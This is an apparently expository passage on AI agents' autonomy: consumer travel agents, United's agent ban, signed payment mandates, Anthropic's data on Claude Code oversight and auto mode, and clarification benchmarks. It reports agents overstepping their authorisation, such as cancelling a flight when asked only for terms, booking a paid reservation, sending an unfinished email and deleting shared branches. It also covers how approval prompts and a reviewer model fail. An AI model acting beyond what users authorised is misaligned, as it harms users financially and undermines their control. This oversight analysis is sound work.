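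Autopilot is also billed by usage, and Quickenden notes that the $30 Copilot licence does not include it. Administrators can track spending and see which groups use it most. Charges for a Cowork task stop when the task ends, but a standing goal in Autopilot can keep generating charges for as long as it is active, even if nobody needs the work any more. The forgotten laptop order would therefore cost the company money even if the agent made no mistakes.

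## Travel-booking agents and United Airlines' ban

Hunter and Autopilot work inside companies, where an administrator can limit what they do. When a consumer gives an agent a credit card and an email account, no administrator limits it, and the airline or restaurant it contacts may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

Instinct, one of these consumer agents, has no app of its own. Users text, phone or email it, and it uses its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, according to Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), an interview with its founder, Noah Shinn. It can read verification codes and pay with a user's bank card. Skift, a travel news service, says it can book and rebook trips "without a single manual step". By late September 2026, transactions through Instinct were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel, although new users still needed an invitation.

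### Three errors by Instinct

In September, a user wrote on X that Instinct had cancelled a flight after they asked it to look up the cancellation terms. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) recounts this post and another from a man in Los Angeles, who had to pay a $200 fee for a restaurant reservation he said he never authorised. Both accounts are unconfirmed and retold second-hand, so they are weak evidence of what happened and don't show how often such errors occur.

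*I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) is a reviewer's first-hand account of the third error. Bhatia was drafting an email to a company's press representative with Instinct's help, and Instinct sent it while Bhatia was still deciding what to write. The mistake caused no harm, and the rest of the month went well. Instinct tracked flight prices, asked airlines for missing loyalty points, and shortlisted hotels for a trip.

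If the first user's account is right, the cancellation went beyond the request, because the user had asked only for information. The model may have misread "cancellation terms" as an order to cancel, or it may have interpreted the request correctly but pressed a button that cancelled the flight instead of showing the terms. Direct Message News mentions reports that Instinct cancelled the flight while trying to display the terms, which would make the cancellation a technical failure.

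An approval prompt before every cancellation would help in both cases, but it is harder to build for a website than for a dedicated tool. The harness can detect and stop a call to a tool named "cancel flight", but when the model operates a browser, the harness may detect only a click on a button marked "Continue".

The restaurant booking also went beyond the request, at least as the man described it. If he had written something like "sort out dinner on Friday", the booking would instead have been a misreading of a vague instruction. Bhatia's case is clearer because the task was to help with a draft and he had not approved the final text. Instinct may have taken one of his edits as approval.

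Bhatia has since told Instinct to always ask for permission. That should make premature emails rarer but can't rule them out. According to Huxiu, Instinct has a firewall for incoming content and a separate gatekeeper for its own actions, which are meant to stop malicious instructions and hallucinations. An unfinished email to the right person is neither, so these safeguards could easily let it through.

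Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales* describes a purchase that went smoothly. Its writer was logged in to Southwest Airlines' website in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and told the agent which flight to book. The agent selected the fare class, filled in the writer's details, and paused, as instructed, so the writer could check the booking. It then paid with the card stored in the writer's Southwest account. Choosing the flight beforehand had settled most of the details that a request like "book me flights" leaves open. Another user might not think to choose the flight first or ask for a pause.

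### What United banned, and why

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that third-party AI agents may not book or manage its flights. Travellers can still use AI to search for and compare itineraries, but a human must complete checkout and check-in. *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* (Corry, 2026) calls United the first major US carrier with such a policy. The ban covers United's app and website. *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026) reports that United also wants to stop autonomous bookings through travel agents and sites that combine offers from many airlines.

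United's first reason for the ban is security. Customers who share their login with an agent may expose sensitive information, and the agent may buy something they didn't want, change their account or spend their miles. This concern applies most directly to agents like Instinct that work from their own computer. The Southwest customer logged in personally, but the agent could still have bought the wrong ticket.

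United also argues that passengers must make legal declarations themselves. At check-in, they confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items, and United says an AI can't do this for them and may break federal rules if it tries. This is the stronger argument for requiring a human at check-in, because an agent can find a passport number in the passenger's email but can't find out by searching whether they have packed a spare battery. The argument is weaker at checkout, where most of the undecided questions are about the traveller's preferences.

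Airlines also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. According to Menon, JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said in response to the ban that airlines are partly worried that "AI intermediaries could eventually seek compensation". Instinct plans to do this by taking a commission from businesses, much as American Express does, while remaining free for users, Shinn told Huxiu. Aviation Week describes a broader fear that airlines will lose influence over prices, extras such as baggage, and loyalty schemes if agents control the booking.

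Shinn defends commissions by arguing that an agent funded by advertising would manipulate its users. But an agent paid by commission earns nothing if the user doesn't travel, and it may earn more from an expensive ticket than a cheap one. This would give it a reason to buy a ticket without asking the user when it should ask first.

### What the ban costs travellers

In effect, United has added an approval prompt that neither the user nor the agent's developer can switch off. A traveller who is awake and has a phone loses perhaps a minute. The ban is a bigger problem for the jobs that best suit a long-running agent. If a fare drops at three in the morning, the agent can only message the user, and the fare may be gone by breakfast. If a storm cancels a flight while the passenger is on another plane without internet access, the agent can't book one of the last seats on the next departure.

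Many travellers may not mind the ban. In a 2026 survey by Expedia and the pollster YouGov, 53% of respondents were comfortable with AI suggesting travel options, but 68% preferred to complete the purchase with a trusted travel brand, even when AI booking was available. CHEQ, which sells tools for screening web traffic, quotes these figures on its blog. Expedia is a travel brand, so it has an interest in the result. The survey measured what people prefer for themselves, and people who prefer to make their own purchases may not object to others using an agent.

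The ban will probably be easier to enforce against some agents than others. Instinct connects from its own cloud computer, and websites can often recognise traffic from data centres. An agent in the customer's own browser uses the customer's internet connection and login, so its clicks look much more like the customer's. United could look for unnaturally fast or regular behaviour, but it would sometimes block a human by mistake.

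The rule also lets an agent compare flights but not complete checkout, and does not address the steps in between. An agent could choose the flight, enter the passenger's name and leave the user only the payment button to press. The user would then have completed the purchase, but perhaps after checking it as little as a busy user checks Autopilot's expense report.

### Agents run by travel companies

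United's ban does not affect the agents that travel companies build for their own customers. In September 2026, Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Customers who use a company's own agent don't have to give their password to a third party. The company can also build an approval prompt into its checkout, where the model can't skip it.

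A few months earlier, Glenn Fogel, who runs Booking.com's parent company, had described the assistant he wanted, according to Fortune (2026). Fogel was on a connecting flight to Aspen that left the gate, waited on the tarmac and then turned back. He wanted an assistant that would propose a solution to such a disruption and carry it out after a single "yes". Fogel was describing an ambition, so his account is weak evidence of where Lola actually pauses for approval.

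A single "yes" is quick, which matters when hundreds of stranded passengers want the same seats. But it may cover a new flight, a later hotel arrival and a different rental car. A traveller who dislikes only the car should be able to change it without losing the flight.

A company's own agent may ask users for approval no more often than an outsider's does. American Airlines' rebooking AI has moved passengers off flights they could still have made, with no human checking its decisions, according to *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026). For example, if a passenger lands 35 minutes before a connecting flight leaves and the software predicts they will miss it, it could give away their seat even though they could reach the gate in time by walking fast.

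Under the flight example's rule for when to ask, the airline should usually message this passenger before rebooking, because a message arrives in seconds and a wrong guess could delay them by a day. If later seats are running out, the airline could reserve one and keep the original seat until the passenger replies or the gate closes. This might leave a seat empty at the airline's expense, whereas a mistake in automatic rebooking mostly harms the passenger.

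### How a purchase can carry proof of permission

An airline that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the customer wanted it. Payment companies have been working on this problem since at least April 2025, when Visa presented a plan to let AI agents pay for things like groceries and plane tickets (O'Brien, 2025, *Visa wants to give AI your credit card*). In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for attaching proof of the user's permission to a purchase.

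AP2 relies on digitally signed documents called "mandates". To sign one, a user's phone combines the document with a secret key stored on the phone to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that phone and that nobody has altered the document since.

Suppose the user with the Lisbon conference is at their phone when the agent finds a flight. In the version of AP2 that Google announced, the purchase works roughly like this:

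1. The airline sends the agent an offer that lists the passenger, the flights, the price of $430 and the refund terms. The airline signs it, which commits it to those terms for a limited time.
2. The phone shows the user the offer. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it. This is the cart mandate.
3. A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part and that the user was present.
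4. The airline checks the signatures, takes the payment and issues the ticket.

If the agent changed the return date after the second step, the signature would no longer match and the airline could refuse the order.

The user can also sign an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions for a later purchase, such as "a refundable return flight to Lisbon for the conference, at most $450, valid until Friday". The agent may then buy a suitable ticket without asking the user again, even overnight. The mandate includes the agent's description of the request in ordinary language. The user confirms this description, and can catch a misreading before the agent spends any money.

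But the mandate covers only the wishes that the user expressed. Suppose the agent buys a refundable ticket for $430 that returns on Friday morning, but the user wanted to be home on Thursday night for a child's birthday. The ticket meets every condition in the mandate and the signature is valid, so the mandate proves that the user permitted the purchase, even though the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. A cart mandate is better evidence of what the user wanted, because the user is shown the Friday date before signing, but a tired user can still overlook it.

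A payment mandate could have prevented one of Instinct's reported errors, the unauthorised reservation, if the restaurant had required one before accepting a booking with a fee. It would not have prevented the flight cancellation or the early email, because neither was a purchase. Mandates could also ease United's concern about unwanted purchases, but they don't give the airline any information about what is in a passenger's suitcase.

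### Who pays for a mistaken booking

The best-known ruling on an airline's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* explains that the chatbot suggested he buy an ordinary ticket and apply for a partial refund within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

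Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this because a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is less accurate than another. It ordered the airline to repay the roughly $483 Moffatt had overpaid, plus about $120 in fees and interest, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The ruling doesn't guarantee a refund to everyone a chatbot misleads. In Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*, Jason Wagner says Expedia's chatbot promised a full refund if he cancelled a $3,519 holiday within 24 hours, but he got only half his money back. Small-claims decisions like Moffatt's don't bind other courts, and Expedia operates in many countries.

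*Moffatt* also concerned a company's own chatbot, which gave a customer false information. If Instinct buys the wrong ticket, the airline may have done nothing wrong. Two law professors at the University of Ottawa had expected the *Moffatt* ruling, and their reasoning depends on which party an AI agent acts for, known as its principal. Air Canada's chatbot acted for Air Canada, but Instinct acts for the traveller, so the same reasoning could leave the traveller to pay for the mistake.

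US card law may not help cardholders much either. The Truth in Lending Act limits their liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Someone who gave an agent their card to book travel would find it hard to show that the agent had none of these. The Act was also written for people, and Direct Message News notes that the same is true of the law of agency, which determines when one party can commit another to a deal.

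| Mistake | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot invents a refund rule | The airline, if a court follows *Moffatt* |
| A traveller's agent buys an unsuitable ticket within its signed limits | The traveller |
| A traveller's agent spends more than its signed limit | Disputed, but the traveller has good evidence |
| A traveller's agent buys a ticket when asked only to search | Probably the traveller, unless the airline or bank agrees to a refund |

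The user might recover the money from the agent's developer, but that depends on their contract, and software companies commonly limit what they owe. The user's best protection is often to cancel quickly. For flights to, from or within the United States, federal rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. An agent that buys a ticket overnight should therefore send the details immediately, so that the user has most of the 24 hours to notice a mistake, such as a wrong return date.

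## Claude Code: how much independence users grant

The evidence on Hunter, Autopilot and Instinct is mostly their makers' descriptions and a few users' stories. There is much better evidence on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with agents, covering how long Claude Code works alone, how often users let it act without approval, and how often they stop it.

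### Two sources of data

Some of the data came from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that thousands of customers made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The sample covers many kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls, so it can't follow a job from start to finish. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software work.

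Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users used the product differently.

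Turn length is a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn even when the user gives it just as much freedom.

### From approving each step to monitoring

At the time of the study, users had to turn on full auto-approval themselves. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used it in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

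The two figures can rise together because auto-approval changes how a user objects. Suppose Claude is editing ten files and the user dislikes the seventh edit. A user who approves each edit can refuse that one without interrupting, but a user who auto-approves edits has to notice it and stop Claude. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by monitoring its work and stepping in when necessary rather than by approving each step.

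Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures are also averages, so the people who turn on auto-approval may not be the ones who interrupt. Some users could be watching closely while others leave the agent unattended.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, suggests that monitoring is often incomplete. In the survey, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. But developers who granted more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result gives some reason to doubt that everyone who stops approving steps starts monitoring them.

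The developers' most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% had stepped in because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command.

### When Claude stops by itself

Claude also limits its own independence by stopping to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their causes, of which these were the most common:

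| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
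| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Offering a choice of approaches and clarifying vague requests account for 48% of Claude's stops, so Claude often consults users about points their instructions leave open. The table doesn't show whether those questions were worth the interruption. It also leaves out the questions Claude should have asked, because Claude doesn't stop when it guesses instead. Some of those guesses probably appear in the other half of the table as corrections from users.

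Asking users to choose also gives them less control than it seems to. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked through a data set with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. If Claude offers two approaches and recommends one, the user may therefore be approving Claude's decision more than making their own.

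### Human involvement and irreversible actions

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is best read as a maximum. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it ruled out human involvement, but sometimes identified involvement where there was none. For instance, it could mistake a customer's message that the agent was only analysing for human involvement. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

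The 0.8% describes single actions, and a job can contain hundreds. If a job had 100 tool calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so the true share of jobs that contain one may be far lower. But the figure for single actions can't show that most jobs are safe to leave unsupervised. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where a team can test a change before releasing it and often restore the old version. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have a very different share of irreversible actions.

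### Do users hold back too much?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than users give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out. If ability had been the only limit, each release should have produced a jump. This suggests that trust and habit also matter, at least for the most ambitious uses. The 45-second median turn, however, is not evidence of an overhang, because a task like changing one line of code needs only a short turn.

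Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with employees supervising the agent less as it improved, but it doesn't show whether they were still supervising it too much.

The comparison with METR's time horizon is even weaker. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is far longer than the longest turns, but it is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model that fails at half of such tasks also needs supervision.

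Later data from another provider support part of Anthropic's argument. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never had two agents working at the same time that week. Codex's ability alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in how people use it. But OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and do work that suits the tool unusually well, so other users are not necessarily being too cautious.

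Outsiders are delegating bigger jobs, though. Among individual Codex users, the share who requested at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated those times, and the agent may not have completed the tasks.

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help, which is closer to what a user needs to know. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they did so for 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users. A user who constantly checks on an agent that is monitoring training may be wasting their time, while one who leaves an agent alone to write that code is probably trusting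 it too much. A single estimate of how much more independence users could grant would hide this difference.

Users also keep some decisions for reasons that have little to do with Claude's ability. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A better model could make more of the decisions about how to do the work, but it would still need to find out from the user what the program is for.

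In the same data, Claude Code took about five actions per message from novices in the subject and about 12 per message from experts. Experts can describe the job more precisely and are better at spotting mistakes, so it is more reasonable for them to let the agent work on its own. Here too, Claude did the classification, including rating users' expertise.

The time people have to check agents' work also limits independence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that these agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. If the agents waited less, they would produce more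 work, but employees would check a smaller share of it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts also use up users' limited attention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A careful user would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the actions were fine, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence about whether users pay attention. By August, users accepted 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, but the contrast suggests that users think about a request when it contains a real decision.

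Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. That could explain a low overall rate, but it doesn't readily explain the drop during a session.

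In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review may not reveal any damage these actions cause, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program.

The flight example's rule for asking leaves out fatigue. It counts each question as a separate cost, such as $5 of attention. But if each needless prompt also makes the user less likely to read the next one, forty harmless prompts can cost more than $200, because the user may then approve an important forty-first prompt without reading it.

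It also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An agent that inferred from 200 quick approvals that its user is happy for it to delete files could be badly wrong.

### Auto mode

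Some users avoid the prompts by turning off all permission checks. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way. In March, Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Future figures on auto-approval will be weaker evidence of trust because many users will have kept the default.

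Auto mode lets harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. It also allows edits within the project, which the user can review and undo later. For most other actions, the second model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower check. The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.

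The second model judges whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old working versions of a program). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Claude would then look for a safer way to do the task or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

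In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Vague instructions are therefore a problem for the reviewing model as well as for the agent.

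In the August test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, while the testers themselves blocked only 13.6%. But the testers were a weak standard for comparison. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the test with planted commands because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

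Auto mode also does little about the errors that developers most often step in to correct. If Claude misunderstands a request and spends an hour building the wrong feature inside the project, it does nothing dangerous for auto mode to block. The user still has to check that the work is what they wanted.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all the code he writes, usually in three or four parallel sessions, and checks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back and reads each review before it goes out.

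## Experiments on when an agent asks and when it assumes

Anthropic's usage data shows how often Claude Code stops to ask, but not how often it guesses when it should have asked. To measure that in experiments, researchers take an instruction that an agent can carry out, remove a detail, and see whether the agent asks for the detail, works it out or goes wrong.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI produced 285 such instructions from three existing collections of tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro has tasks in which agents repair real programs, and MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use a wide range of tools. The researchers kept only tasks on which models did reasonably well with full instructions, so that later failures would mostly come from the missing information.

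### How LHAW removes information

A language model divided each instruction into pieces of information and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", but for whom and how long? |
| Constraint | Limits, rules and methods | "Book a reasonable flight", but on what budget? |
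| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", but which one? |
| Context | Background that people in the organisation share | "Send the report to the team", but which team? |

The model also gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how much damage a wrong value would do, and guessability measures how easily an agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

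criticality × (1 − guessability)

Suppose an instruction calls for reading one file and creating another, and a mistake about either would ruin the task. The agent could find the first file's name by listing the folder, so the priority of that detail is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The agent has no way to find the second file's name, so its priority is 1.

These scores are only the model's predictions. In one TheAgentCompany task, the agent has to calculate employees' earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version doesn't say what to calculate, but it still asks for a column headed "Total Earnings", so an agent could probably work it out. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each shortened instruction several times and classified it by the results:

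- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeed, but the results vary.
- **Benign:** every run reaches the same successful result.

They discarded instructions that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign instructions. The benign ones are useful for testing whether an agent proceeds without asking the user when it should.

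### What agents lost and how much they recovered

Pu and colleagues tested each agent with and without a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-4.1 played the user, with access to the original instruction, and answered questions about the missing pieces. The table shows how many of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Detail missing | Detail missing, can ask | Trials with a question | Points gained per question |
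|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

A user who delegates an errand usually gets one attempt, not three, so success in practice would be lower.

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. Asking often helped it more on SWE-Bench Pro, where it asked in 81% of trials and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials, and its score stayed at 79%. For that work, GPT-5.2 is the better choice for someone who would rather answer a question than receive a faulty program.

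Nearly all the benefit came from the outcome-critical tasks. In MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2's success rate on these tasks rose from 14% to 76%. Its success rate on benign tasks fell from 95% to 85%, but that is only two tasks out of 20 and could be chance.

Even when the user had the missing information, agents mostly did not return to their original level of performance. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. The model judged that agents had asked too little in 26% of all trials with questions, and in 48% of those that failed.

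The agents' instructions said that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. Few users give such instructions, so the agents would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 asks fewer questions when they disrupt the user more. One version of the prompt described a user waiting in a live session to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

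Sonnet asked the waiting user 266 questions over 300 trials and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 for each question to the executive. This suggests Sonnet mostly dropped its less useful questions with the executive, as it should under the rule for asking in the flight example when interruptions are more disruptive.

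Sonnet also took the task into account, asking the waiting user roughly once per trial on outcome-critical tasks and the executive roughly once in five trials on benign ones. But the prompt stated fairly directly how readily to ask, so the test doesn't show that Sonnet would work this out from a full calendar.

### Vague wording and missing details

In one TheAgentCompany task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, using an exact colour code it is given. If someone deletes the colour, leaving "Change the background color of top-header cells", it is easy to see that a detail is missing. But if they replace it with "a specific shade of blue", the sentence looks complete, and the agent may pick a blue without asking.

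On TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when details were deleted from the instructions, but 19.2% when details were reworded vaguely. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may let them notice that something is missing.

That result comes from one older model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in four harnesses over 20,160 runs and found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was vague. The success rate was 25.0% with a vague goal and 12.5% with a missing one.

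Nobody answered the agents' questions in those runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the full instruction. Estimated success rose to 31.6% for vague goals and 36.6% for missing ones. A missing goal therefore seems to be worse than a vague one when the user is away, but more likely to prompt a useful question when the user is available. Missing context and constraints remained worse than vague ones even after this adjustment.

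### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* used 84 of the LHAW instructions to measure how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers inserted the missing information at fixed points in the run instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

When MCP-Atlas tasks left out the goal, agents that never received it succeeded 40% of the time. Success was 78% if the goal arrived 10% of the way through the task, 50% if it arrived at 30%, and 39% at 70%. Information about inputs helped for longer, until about the halfway point. Receiving it at 90% lowered success to 25%, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

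The paper explains the difference with an upper limit on the value V of an answer at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an agent spends 30 actions building a report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters, nearly all of that work depends on the mistake, but a wrong data file affects only the steps that use it. Late information can be worse than none because the agent has to reconcile it with finished work.

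In a separate test on TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas figures come from small groups of short tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for a job that lasts weeks. But it makes sense for an agent to settle the goal before it starts, and to look for the right file itself before asking.

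### Deep research agents

A language model chose which details LHAW removed, and people may leave out different ones. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with real users, three junior researchers who spent two weeks putting questions to DR Tulu, a deep research agent that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again.

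Wen and colleagues compared 203 first questions with their final versions, 176 of which contained new information. The first versions most often lacked scope, such as a period or population (45%), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). The researchers then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results. Three agents answered both versions of each benchmark question, and another model scored each report against the full question.

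These are the results on one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing | Score with full question | Score with details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

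"Noticed nothing" means that neither the agent's recorded reasoning nor its report mentioned a gap. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from its questions, because a reply that only asks for clarification contains little that can earn credit.

The agents asked far less often than most of those in LHAW. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues did not tell them anything might be missing. The models and tasks also differed, so this may not explain the whole gap.

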